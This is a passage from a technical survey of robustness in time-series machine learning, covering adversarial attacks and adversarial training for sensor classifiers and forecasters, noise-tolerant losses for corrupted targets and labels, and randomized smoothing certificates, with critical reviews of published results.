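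Windows may also vary in length, but many networks expect a fixed number of readings, so developers pad shorter windows with zeros. No sensor produced these zeros, so an attack must not change them. The usual method is to multiply the perturbation by a mask that is 1 for real readings and 0 for padding. The attack has to apply the mask as it runs, because removing changes to the padding afterwards may remove the part that fooled the model.

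Recurrent networks process one reading at a time and carry an internal state forward. The gradient for an early reading is therefore a product of the slopes at all later steps. If each slope is 0.9, the gradient for the first of 100 readings shrinks by a factor of about 34,000, and if each is 1.05, it grows 125-fold. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves the first reading by the full limit even when the effect is negligible. Some training code also cuts the gradient off after a fixed number of steps to save memory. An attack that reuses this code doesn't account for how the earliest readings affect the output, so the model may look more robust than it is.

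An attack on a forecaster raises its squared error. For example, a forecaster that extends the last two readings in a straight line predicts 1.4 from readings of 1.0 and 1.2. If the true next reading is 1.3, the squared error is 0.01. FGSM with a limit of 0.1 lowers the first reading to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.3, which raises the forecast to 1.7 and the squared error to 0.16. But if the true next reading were exactly 1.4, the gradient would be zero and FGSM would change nothing. The same happens if an attacker who doesn't know the future uses the model's own forecast as the target, and a random start solves the problem in both cases.

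Mode and Hoque (2020) were among the first to apply such attacks to models that predict values from several channels. An attacker who wants a forecast that is too low, not just wrong, can maximize the negative of the forecast instead of the squared error.

The developer also has to decide how much unaltered data to keep. Mądry and colleagues replace every training example with an attacked one, whereas Han trains on both kinds. A general form of the loss is

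λ × clean loss + (1 − λ) × attacked loss,

where λ = 0 gives full replacement and λ = 0.5 gives both equal weight. Another option is to train on clean data first and then *fine-tune*, which means to continue training the finished model, here on attacked windows.

The set S doesn't have to be defined by a norm limit. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) keeps the min-max objective but measures perturbations with a distance related to DTW.

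### Comparisons on public datasets

Siddiqui and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking adversarial attacks and defenses for time-series data*, adapted adversarial training and two of its variants from images to time series. One variant adds a penalty when the predictions for the clean and attacked windows differ, and the other adds layers that smooth the network's internal signals. Their tests of the defences were unusually thorough for the field at the time, using PGD with 100 steps from each of 10 random starts as well as gradient-free attacks.

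Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, covered more models but tested them less rigorously. They attacked seven networks on five forecasting datasets and one classification dataset, where the task is to tell from brain signals whether a person's eyes are open. One recurrent network classified 82% of the brain-signal windows correctly. FGSM reduced this to 59% and PGD to 62%. After retraining on both clean and attacked windows, the network classified 81% correctly under FGSM and 65% under PGD.

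Two details make these gains hard to interpret. Galib and Bashyal tested the retrained models on the "original perturbed testing data", which seems to mean windows altered to fool the models before retraining. An attacker would compute new perturbations against the retrained models. FGSM also did more damage than PGD in most of their experiments, although PGD can step in the same direction as FGSM and then refine the perturbation. On electricity data, FGSM raised the recurrent network's error from 0.03 to 0.26, while PGD raised it only to 0.18. Galib and Bashyal tuned the perturbation limits and step sizes separately for each attack and model, so either the limits differed between the attacks or PGD was badly tuned.

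Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* that defences lowered forecasting error by 72.41% on electricity data and 94.81% on data used to predict when hard disks will fail. The defences combined adversarial training with other ways of hardening the model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

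Han averaged results over the UCR archive, which had grown to 128 datasets by then. The perturbation limit was 0.1, and the network was InceptionTime, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters along the series). Han compared PGD training with a defence that needs less computation, an ensemble of six networks. Five alter their input, for instance by adding noise, deleting random readings or smoothing the series, and the sixth leaves it unaltered.

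| | Ordinary training | PGD training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy under BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Training time (ordinary = 1) | 1 | 22 | 6.5 |

PGD training therefore recovered about ten of the 39 percentage points lost to the PGD attack. Han concludes that the ensemble defends better overall, but part of its apparent strength may come from randomness. Most of its networks alter the input differently each time, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. An attacker who knows this can average the gradient over many draws, but Han doesn't report testing the ensemble against this attack.

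### A beam monitor at CERN

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a classifier in use at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Bent crystals steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. This *channeling* works only within a small range of angles, so operators rotate each crystal while two monitors record particle losses. At the right angle, losses fall near the crystal and peak sharply at the absorber.

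A convolutional network labels each window of the two-channel signal as "channeling", "no channeling" or "partial well", which is a weaker effect at an undesirable angle. Experts had labelled 1,689 windows, and the network reached a clean accuracy of 93.9% on 296 test windows. A false "channeling" could make operators stop at a poor angle, while a missed one makes them scan again.

No attacker appears in this study. Fink and colleagues use adversarial perturbations to find the worst effect that plausible noise could have. They distinguish two sources of noise. Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors together, while electronic noise affects each one separately. At time t, the change in channel c is

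σ_c × (0.10 × u_t + 0.02 × v_t,c),

where σ_c is the channel's standard deviation in that window, and u and v are numbers between −1 and 1 that the attack chooses. The value u_t is the same for both channels, and v_t,c is separate for each. They based the limits of 0.10 and 0.02 on noise in recorded signals.

Each channel can therefore change by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the two changes can differ by at most 0.04. An ordinary L-infinity limit of 0.12 would let them differ by up to 0.24. Channeling moves the two channels in opposite directions, so an attack under the ordinary limit could imitate or hide it far more easily than shared beam noise could.

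#### Windows that no signal can produce

The software z-normalizes each channel of a window and pads the window with zeros to 630 readings before passing it to the network. Standard attack tools perturb this processed window, and many of the resulting inputs do not correspond to any real signal.

Z-normalization turns a window with the readings 1, 2 and 3 into −1.225, 0 and 1.225, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An attack on the normalized values might raise the middle one to 0.1. The mean is then 0.033, but z-normalization always produces a mean of 0, so no raw window leads to this input. Normalizing again gives about −1.257, 0.067 and 1.190, which spreads the change over all three values and may undo the attack. Adding 0.1 to every normalized value might also change the network's prediction, but z-normalization completely removes any such constant shift in the raw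 signal.

Fink and colleagues therefore combined the noise model, normalization and padding into one differentiable layer in front of the network. PGD adjusts u and v, the layer turns them into a correctly processed window, and the gradient flows back through every step. They also rebuilt each successful attack as a raw signal and checked whether it still fooled the complete system.

Before this check, the tool attacked the normalized values directly and could also change the padding, and it reported a robust accuracy of 9.5%. After the check, it reported 76.7%. Smaller omissions also distorted the results. When the attack treated the normalization's mean and standard deviation as fixed, a second tool reported 77.7%, compared with 86.8% after the check. When the attack ignored the padding mask, the figures were 71.6% before the check and 91.9% after it.

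With the full layer in place, the reported and checked figures agreed. For nominally the same attack, one tool gave 79.4% and the other 83.8%. The lower figure is the better estimate, because a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one.

Even 79.4% may be too high. Another variant, which attacked the normalized values but respected the padding and normalized the result again, gave a robust accuracy of only 66.9% both before and after the check. If all its successful perturbations obeyed the noise model, the main attack missed many of them. Or the check may have been looser than the noise model. Fink and colleagues describe it as covering the padding and each channel's total limit, which would not exclude perturbations that push the two channels apart.

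#### Fine-tuning and a misleading scan

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on PGD examples that they computed afresh during training. They tested it at three limits, each given here as the shared part plus the separate part:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.05 + 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.10 + 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
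| Robust accuracy at 0.20 + 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

At the largest limit, the gain is 55 of the 296 test windows, too many to be due to chance. The gain in clean accuracy is a single window. Fink and colleagues also say that fine-tuning worked better here than adversarial training from the start, but they give no figures.

They define robust accuracy as the share of windows whose predicted label the attack couldn't change, whether or not that label was correct. The network mislabels 17 unaltered windows, so the share of windows that stay correctly labeled at the largest perturbation limit could be as low as 52%.

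The network classifies a new window each time a reading arrives, and operators watch how the probabilities change over time. An error in one window would look like a glitch, but a run of errors could mislead them. A run is harder to produce than a single error because consecutive windows share almost all their readings. An attacker can't choose a new perturbation for each window, so the same changes have to keep causing errors as their position in the window shifts.

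Fink and colleagues optimized one perturbation of the raw signal against windows 190 to 205 of a single scan. The perturbation changed the label from "channeling" to "partial well" in the targeted region, and the probabilities moved smoothly, without the jumps that might alert an operator. The network averages its filter outputs over the whole window, so a pattern's exact position has little influence. This may be why the errors persisted. Because the result comes from one scan, it doesn't show how common such perturbations are.

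### Forecasters with an alarm

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, limit the attacker with an alarm instead of a norm limit. Their forecaster, SpaceTime, is a *state-space model*, which summarizes past readings in an internal state and updates it with learned matrices. The attacker knows the model, the alarm and its threshold, and may add any perturbation to the readings that doesn't set off the alarm. Anand and Pappas consider this more realistic than a norm limit, since most real attackers are constrained by detection.

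They tried two alarms, one that responds to a large forecasting error and one that responds to a large reconstruction error from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series and reconstructs it. The attack followed the gradient in steps of fixed L2 length and stopped just before the alarm would sound. They first trained the model on clean data, then repeatedly attacked a batch of windows and fine-tuned the model to predict the true future values from the altered readings.

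In Anand and Pappas's main test, the model predicts one customer's electricity use over the next 12 hours from the previous 84. Fine-tuning lowered the mean absolute error on clean data from 48.2 to between 46.2 and 46.4. Under attack, the error after fine-tuning was 224.9 with the autoencoder alarm and 107.9 with the other alarm. They don't report the error under attack before fine-tuning, so these figures don't show how much robustness fine-tuning added.

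The 107.9 also reflects the alarm more than the model. The attack algorithm tries to raise the L2 norm of the forecasting error, and the alarm limits that same norm. With a threshold of 400 and 12 hourly forecasts, the mean absolute error can't exceed 400/√12 ≈ 115, however vulnerable the model is.

Three further datasets, all with the autoencoder alarm, do allow a comparison before and after fine-tuning. The last column is the attacked error minus the clean error:

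| Dataset | Clean error | Attacked error | Error added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

Error under attack fell by 5% for traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for births. Only the traffic result looks like a gain in robustness, and it is small. The river forecaster became much more accurate on clean data, but the attack then added almost twice as much error as before. The attack barely affected the births forecaster in either version. Anand and Pappas attribute the better forecasts on clean electricity data to less overfitting. Fine-tuning on clean or randomly perturbed windows might have had the same effect, but they report no such control.

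They also analyse where the vulnerability comes from. In a simplified linear version of the model, the worst error equals the largest factor by which the model can stretch a perturbation between input and forecast. If the matrices that carry the state forward amplify the perturbation at each step, the bounds on this factor grow exponentially with the length of the window or of the forecast. Keeping these matrices stable could therefore improve robustness without adversarial training.

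### Is the trained model robust?

Measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with 40-step PGD. It classified 95.6% of test images correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under 40-step PGD, 91.8% under 100-step PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 random starts. For a network trained on small colour photographs, increasing the number of attack steps from 7 to 20 reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

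In the forecasting study, Anand and Pappas devised an attack that needs neither gradients nor access to the model. It multiplies the whole input by a factor chosen to avoid triggering the forecasting-error alarm. On the births data, PGD produced an error of 379.5 and scaling produced 922.4. On the traffic data, the errors were 0.069 and 0.261. PGD fell far short of the worst case, probably in part because its steps were too small, so low errors under the same kind of attack are weak evidence of robustness.

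A model can also overfit to the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at a large limit learned to handle FGSM examples but had no robustness to PGD. This can happen with the one-reading score described earlier. A model with that score classifies the unaltered window and the FGSM window correctly but misclassifies the point halfway between them, which FGSM training never produces.

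PGD training covers many more points within the limit, but its benefit may vary between attacks. In Han's main experiment, it raised accuracy by 12.4 points under the closely related BIM but by only 4.6 points under SWAP, an attack designed for time series. A second network, tested on part of the archive, gained about 15 points under both, so this pattern may not be general. Protection can also end abruptly just beyond the training limit, where the digits network's accuracy dropped sharply.

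*Masked gradients* also create false confidence. A model's gradients are masked when they no longer indicate which input changes would do harm. For example, if the software rounds each reading to the nearest 0.05, a tiny change in the reading usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress, although a change of 0.05 may be as harmful as ever. An attacker can get around this by computing gradients as if there were no rounding, building the perturbation on a similar model, or using an attack that doesn't need gradients.

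Adversarial training doesn't rely on masking, and it has a better record than most alternatives. Siddiqui and colleagues chose their three defences because these had withstood stronger attacks on images when many others had failed. A developer can also test the model much harder than it was trained, with more steps, several random starts, different step sizes, gradient-free attacks, and attacks adapted to any randomness or preprocessing in the system. If accuracy barely falls as the attacks get stronger, the model's robustness is less uncertain.

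The objective that Mądry and colleagues describe as a guarantee is one only if somebody can compute its inner maximum or prove an upper bound on it. Verification programs can do this for some networks. Fink and colleagues didn't attempt it for the CERN classifier because most verification programs would need special extensions to handle z-normalization, which divides by a standard deviation that depends on the perturbed readings.

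## Noise-tolerant losses and training with random noise

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered readings at use, but it assumes that the training data are correct. Sensor data often aren't, because the faults that disturb a deployed model also occur while developers record its training data. Corruption can affect four parts of the process, and each calls for a different method:

| Corrupted part | Example | Methods |
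|---|---|---|
| Input readings at use | The strap slips while the wearer is walking | Adversarial training, training with random noise, penalties on output changes, randomized smoothing |
| Input readings in training | A recorded window contains a spike | Removing or repairing training windows |
| Value to be forecast | The sensor drops out at the moment the model should predict | Absolute, Huber and adaptive robust losses |
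| Class label | An annotator marks standing as sitting | Generalized and symmetric cross-entropy |

In forecasting, one fault can corrupt both inputs and targets. If a model predicts each reading from the previous 16, a single spike in the training series is the target of one window and an input in the next 16.

### Losses for corrupted targets

The *residual* r is the actual value minus the forecast. Half the squared error is r²/2, and the absolute error is |r|. The *Huber loss*, which Huber introduced in 1964 according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), combines the two:

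r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ × (|r| − δ/2) otherwise.

It is quadratic for residuals up to the threshold δ and grows in a straight line beyond it. Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, gives a formula that covers a whole family of losses:

ρ(r, α, c) = (|α − 2|/α) × [((r/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1].

The scale c determines which residuals count as small, and the shape α determines how the loss treats large ones. As α approaches 2, the formula approaches half the squared error. At α = 1 it is a smooth relative of the Huber loss, and as α approaches 0 it becomes log(r²/(2c²) + 1). With δ and c set to 1, the losses compare as follows:

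| Loss | Loss at a residual of 10 | Gradient at 0.5 | Gradient at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Absolute error | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber | 9.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Barron, α = 1 | 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.995 |
| Barron, α = 0 | 3.9 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Barron, α = −2 | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.015 |

The size of the loss gradient determines how strongly an example influences the model during training. A residual of 10 has 20 times the influence of a residual of 0.5 under squared error, twice the influence under the Huber loss, and less than half the influence under the loss with α = 0.

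If α is very low, the loss nearly disregards large residuals. The model's forecasts may all be poor at the start of training, so it would then have little to learn from. Barron suggests starting with a higher α and lowering it gradually. Even then, the model may never learn about rare but real events, such as a surge in electricity use, because a large residual can come from either a sensor error or a poor forecast.

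The adaptive version learns α along with the model's weights. Lowering α never raises ρ on any residual, so if training minimized ρ alone, it would always push α to its lowest allowed value. Barron therefore turns the loss into a probability distribution and minimizes its negative logarithm, which adds a term that grows as α falls from 2. With c = 1, moving from α = 2 to α = 0 lowers this negative log-likelihood by about 45.5 on a residual of 10 but raises it by 0.57 on a perfect forecast. If the model predicts all other targets perfectly, the move lowers the total once about one target in 80 is off by 10. Barron's own experiments are on images.

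### Forecasters trained on contaminated series

These losses limit the effect of a wrong target, but not that of a wrong input. Consider a model that multiplies the last reading by a single weight to predict the next one. In five training pairs the last readings are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each next reading is the same as the last, so the correct weight is 1. A fault then changes one value in the fifth pair from 2 to 12:

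| Training data | Weight with squared error | Weight with Huber (δ = 1) | Weight with absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fault in the target | 3 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Fault in the input | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The Huber loss caps the residual, but the gradient with respect to the weight is the capped residual times the input reading. A spike in the input makes the gradient large again, and all three losses fail.

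*RobustTSF* (Cheng, Wen and colleagues, ICLR 2024) deals with both kinds of fault. In its contamination model, each reading becomes an anomaly with probability η. A constant anomaly adds a fixed offset to the reading, a missing-value anomaly replaces it with a fixed value such as zero, and a Gaussian anomaly adds a large random error with mean zero.

They first assume that only the targets are corrupted. Their main theorem applies to constant and missing anomalies, and it requires that

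loss(forecast, true value) + loss(forecast, corrupted value) = C,

where C may differ between windows but must not depend on the model. The average loss on contaminated data is then (1 − 2η) times the average loss on clean data, plus a constant. If η is below one half, the same model minimizes both.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that absolute error, unlike squared error, meets the condition. Their proof shows that this holds only for forecasts between the true and the corrupted value. For example, if the true value is 1 and the corrupted value is 11, the two absolute errors sum to 10 for a forecast of 3 (2 + 8) and for a forecast of 5 (4 + 6), but to 12 for a forecast of 0 (1 + 11).

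That exception is harmless if the model can predict every clean value exactly, because a forecast below 1 would be worse on both counts. But real readings vary unpredictably. If they scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 and a fault raises 20% of them by 10, squared error shifts the best forecast by 2.0 and absolute error shifts it by 0.32. For Gaussian anomalies, Cheng and colleagues prove that both losses are minimized at the true value, because the errors are centred on it.

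Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained a recurrent network on Traffic, a dataset from road sensors in California, and measured the mean absolute error on clean test data in standard deviations of the series. With 20% of the targets missing, the error was 0.210 after training with absolute error and 0.302 after training with squared error. With 20% Gaussian anomalies, the errors were 0.206 and 0.214, respectively.

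When inputs were corrupted, the error depended mostly on the position of the anomaly. Training on clean inputs gave an error of 0.194. With 20% of readings missing, the error rose only to about 0.205 when the gaps were at the front or in the middle of the training windows, but to 0.251 when they were at the back, because the forecast depends most on the latest readings.

RobustTSF, the method that Cheng and colleagues built on these findings, has four steps:

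1. Fit a trend to the whole training series. The trend s minimizes the sum of |reading − s| plus a penalty on every bend in s.
2. Give each window an anomaly score, which is the distance between its readings and the trend. The recommended version uses only the last reading.
3. Discard windows with a score of 0.3 or more.
4. Train on the remaining windows with absolute error.

If a window's last reading is 1.6 and the trend there is 1.0, the score is 0.6 and the window is removed. Removal does not depend on the window's target, so the share of corrupted targets among the remaining windows should stay about the same, and limiting their effect is left to the absolute error.

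The table gives test errors on Traffic after the last round of training, with anomalies in 30% of the training readings. The "replace and retrain" method trains a forecaster, replaces readings that are far from its predictions, and trains again.

| Method | No added anomalies | Constant | Missing | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.199 | 0.235 | 0.451 | 0.304 |
| Absolute error | 0.202 | 0.245 | 0.307 | 0.234 |
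| Replace and retrain | 0.193 | 0.230 | 0.281 | 0.223 |
| RobustTSF | 0.185 | 0.209 | 0.250 | 0.205 |

Absolute error alone did not help with constant anomalies, probably because these added only half a standard deviation and so produced few large residuals. RobustTSF performed best in every column, although Cheng and colleagues kept its settings fixed and tuned the rival method's threshold to each anomaly type. Both parts of RobustTSF contribute to its performance. On the Electricity dataset with 30% of readings missing, replacing absolute error with squared error raised RobustTSF's best error from 0.194 to 0.249.

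The abstract's claim that RobustTSF outperforms all existing approaches is slightly too strong. When methods are compared at their best round of training instead of their last, a variant that replaces suspect readings during training had an error of 0.233 on Traffic with 30% missing readings, against 0.243 for RobustTSF. However, finding the best round requires a clean test set, which a developer with only contaminated data wouldn't have.

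### Wrong class labels

With cross-entropy, the loss −log p grows without limit as the probability p of the given label approaches zero. A mislabelled window that the model classifies correctly therefore has a very high loss. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, propose a loss with a ceiling:

GCE = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

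The loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it equals 1 − p, the classification version of absolute error.

*Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) instead adds a second term to cross-entropy, with the roles of the label and the prediction reversed:

SCE = α × (−log p) + β × (−Σ p_k log y_k).

α and β are weights, and y_k is 1 for the given label and 0 for all others. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so the developer replaces it with a constant, usually −4, which makes the reversed term 4 × (1 − p). As *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) points out, GCE replaces cross-entropy entirely, whereas SCE keeps it as a separate term. The SCE loss on a wrong label is therefore still unbounded, and a developer has to choose a small α to reduce it.

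A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The next table shows how hard each loss pushes up the score of the given label:

| Loss | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| SCE, α = 0.1, β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Absolute error, 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With cross-entropy, a label to which the model assigns very low probability produces a gradient ten times as large as one the model already predicts. With the other three losses, the label the model already predicts produces the larger gradient. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) attributes absolute error's robustness to this difference, since misclassified examples may be mislabelled. But they may also be correctly labelled and difficult, and a model trained with absolute error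 then learns them very slowly. GCE and SCE are compromises between the risk of fitting wrong labels and the risk of learning difficult examples too slowly.

The theory behind these losses rests on a symmetry condition. A loss is symmetric if its sum over all c possible labels is the same constant C for every window and every model. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, and all wrong labels are equally likely. For a symmetric loss,

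average noisy loss = (1 − ηc/(c − 1)) × average clean loss + ηC/(c − 1).

The factor in front of the clean loss is positive when η is below (c − 1)/c, so the same model minimizes both the noisy and the clean loss. With the ten labels of CAPTURE-24, the limit on η is 90%. Absolute error is symmetric because the values of 1 − p_k always sum to c − 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, since with two labels the sum is 1.39 if both have a probability of 0.5 and 4.62 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. With c = 2, the formula has the same form as the forecasting theorem of Cheng and colleagues, who extended this idea from labels to forecasts.

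The 90% tolerance may not hold in practice, because the result compares the best possible models given unlimited data, while a real network has few examples and may memorize wrong labels. Annotators are also more likely to confuse sitting with standing than with bicycling, so their errors aren't uniform. In *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024) point out that the error rate can change over time within a sequence. They argue that methods that assume a fixed rate then perform worse, so they estimate the changing rate from the data.

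Liu and Tanaka (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Noisy-Label Time-Series Classification via Dynamic Time Warping*, measured how much uniform label noise harms time-series classifiers. They corrupted 10% or 20% of the training labels in four datasets, ten times each, and kept the test labels clean. One dataset has 500 training electrocardiograms in five classes. On this dataset, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training series under dynamic time warping scored 83.5% at 10% noise and 74.2% at 20%. Liu and Tanaka's method, which groups similar series and assigns each group its majority label, scored 91.3% and 90.2%.

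At 20% noise, the better of the two variants gained 12 to 16 percentage points on every dataset. But copying a single label is a weak baseline, because every wrong label passes into the predictions. The method also isn't a loss, so while these results support the general idea of limiting the influence of any one label, they don't show how well GCE or SCE would do on sensor data.

### Training with random noise

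For altered readings at use, the simplest training method is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every window and keep the original target. To see its effect, let g_i be the slope of the forecast with respect to reading i, and let ε_i be the noise on that reading, with standard deviation σ. For small noise, the forecast changes by about Σ g_i ε_i. If the residual without noise is r, the squared error becomes

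(r − Σ g_i ε_i)² = r² − 2r Σ g_i ε_i + (Σ g_i ε_i)².

Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes because ε_i has mean zero, and the last term becomes σ² Σ g_i². So training with noise is roughly the same as training on clean windows with a penalty:

squared error + σ² × (squared L2 norm of the input gradient).

For linear models this is exact. Curved models have a further term proportional to the residual, which is small when the model fits well.

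The penalty can change which model has the lower loss. The earlier straight-line forecaster gives the last two readings weights of −1 and 2, whose squares add up to 5, so with σ = 0.1 its penalty is 0.05. A forecaster that just repeats the last reading has a single weight of 1 and a penalty of 0.01. If the series rises or falls steadily by 0.1 per step, repeating also incurs a squared error of 0.01, for a total of 0.02, which is lower than the straight-line forecaster's 0.05. If the series changes by 0.3 per step, the total for repeating is 0.10, and the straight-line forecaster has the lower loss.

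Training with random noise reduces a model's sensitivity to input changes, which attackers exploit, but penalizes it only weakly. In the toy walking classifier, a change chosen by an attacker moved the score ten times as far as typical noise of the same L2 norm, so its squared effect is a hundred times the penalty from noise training. Developers also train on noisy windows to prepare a base model for randomized smoothing, and a related method exists for probabilistic forecasters.

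### Penalizing a change of output

Noise training still compares each noisy forecast with the target. Belkhouja and colleagues distinguish such data augmentation from losses that directly require similar inputs to produce similar outputs. *Stability training* is an example of the latter:

L(f(x), y) + λ × D(f(x), f(x + ε)).

L is the usual loss on the clean window, ε is Gaussian noise, and D measures the difference between the two outputs. If D is the squared difference, small noise again penalizes the input gradient, this time by λσ² times its squared norm. The developer can therefore strengthen the penalty by raising λ, without using larger noise that might hide the signal.

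*TRADES* replaces the random noise with the worst perturbation in the allowed set S:

L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/p′) over all labels, where p and p′ are a label's probabilities before and after the perturbation. In the earlier FGSM example with five readings, the probability of "walking" fell from 0.574 to 0.450, which gives a divergence of 0.031. With β = 6, the penalty is 0.19, added to a clean loss of 0.55. PGD approximates the maximum. It again starts from a random point, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the unaltered window.

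Neither penalty uses the label, so a wrong label can't corrupt the penalty itself. Both can also use unlabelled recordings, which are often plentiful when labelling requires a camera or a cardiologist. However, the penalty rewards stable outputs whether or not they are correct. A model that gives the same answer to every window has a penalty of zero, and only the clean loss rules it out. As with adversarial training, neither method proves that the output stays the same.

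### Tolerant training and sensitive models

A model trained with a noise-tolerant loss does not necessarily tolerate noisy readings. Suppose a linear forecaster predicts the next value from the last two readings and is trained on clean straight-line series with many different levels and slopes. Weights of −1 and 2 predict every target exactly, so squared, absolute and Huber loss all reach their minimum at these weights. If a spike later adds 10 to the last reading, the forecast moves by 20 whichever loss the developer used. The Huber threshold limits the effect of large residuals during training but is not part of the deployed model.

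Experiments support this. Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025), in *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies*, trained RobustTSF on clean Traffic data and then tested it on input windows disturbed by a lasting anomaly that did not affect the future values. Its error rose from 0.193 to 0.514. The error of their own method, which trains on artificially disturbed windows, rose only from 0.155 to 0.186, but its training anomalies came from the same formula as the test anomalies. Their method had a higher error than RobustTSF (0.512 compared with 0.424) when 10% of the readings had isolated Gaussian spikes, which its training did not include.

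Cheng and colleagues also added a separate step at test time that replaces a suspicious last reading with the trend. Even so, RobustTSF's error on Electricity rose from 0.177 on clean data to 0.302 when 5% of the test readings were missing.

The thought experiment assumes clean training data, but contaminated data can themselves make a model sensitive to sensor errors. In the five training pairs above, one faulty target raised the weight from 1 to 3 under squared error, so the model would triple every later sensor error. Under the Huber loss, the weight rose only to 1.33. A noise-tolerant loss can therefore indirectly improve robustness at use when training targets contain large errors.

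But contamination can also make a model too insensitive. In the same example, the faulty input lowered the weight to 0.2. *AdaTrendLike* (2026) reports a similar effect in anomaly detection, where contaminated training data inflated the variance treated as normal and made anomalies harder to detect. If a detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations and contamination doubles its estimate of the standard deviation, a reading that should score 5 scores 2.5 and triggers no alarm.

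Ekstrand and colleagues' results partly test the reply. After training on series with isolated anomalies, RobustTSF had errors between 0.43 and 0.52 under the lasting input anomaly, about the same as the 0.51 after clean training, so contamination did not make this forecaster noticeably more sensitive. But RobustTSF discards suspicious windows and uses absolute error, so a model trained on the same data with squared error might have done worse.

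## Randomized smoothing of a classifier

Randomized smoothing proves that a deployed model will keep its label on a new window under any change within a certified radius, which none of the training methods discussed so far does. The proof requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base model, x a window, and ε independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every reading. Written as a formula, the smoothed model g is

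g(x) = the label c for which the probability of f(x + ε) = c is highest.

This highest probability is the *vote share* p. If f labels 90% of all possible noisy copies "walking", then g(x) is "walking" and p is 0.9. (A forecaster has no labels to vote on, so there a percentile takes the place of the vote.)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that, if p is above one half, g returns the same label for every window x + δ with

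L2 norm of δ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, a vote share of 0.9 with σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At a vote share of one half, the radius is zero.

The full theorem also uses the runner-up's share q, and its radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). If σ is 0.5, "walking" gets 60% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, while the shorter formula gives only 0.13. Cohen and colleagues use the shorter formula, which sets q to 1 − p, because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up.

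The theorem makes no assumption about f, and for a given kind of noise, the certificate depends only on the vote shares. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property. But the certificate applies only to g, so a developer who certifies the smoothed model and then deploys the base model has no guarantee.

### Why the worst base model is a half-space

The proof has four steps.

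1. Moving the input from x to x + δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies by δ and leaves its shape unchanged. The two clouds overlap, so the votes in one limit what the votes in the other can be.
2. Suppose f labels 90% of the first cloud "walking". The proof looks for the base model that meets this condition and gives "walking" the fewest votes in the second cloud. The other labels cover only 10% of the first cloud, and they do the most harm at points that are rare in the first cloud and common in the second.
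3. The ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's grows with the distance travelled in the direction of δ and depends on nothing else. The worst base model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "walking" on the near side and another label on the far side. Each side is a *half-space*. This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.
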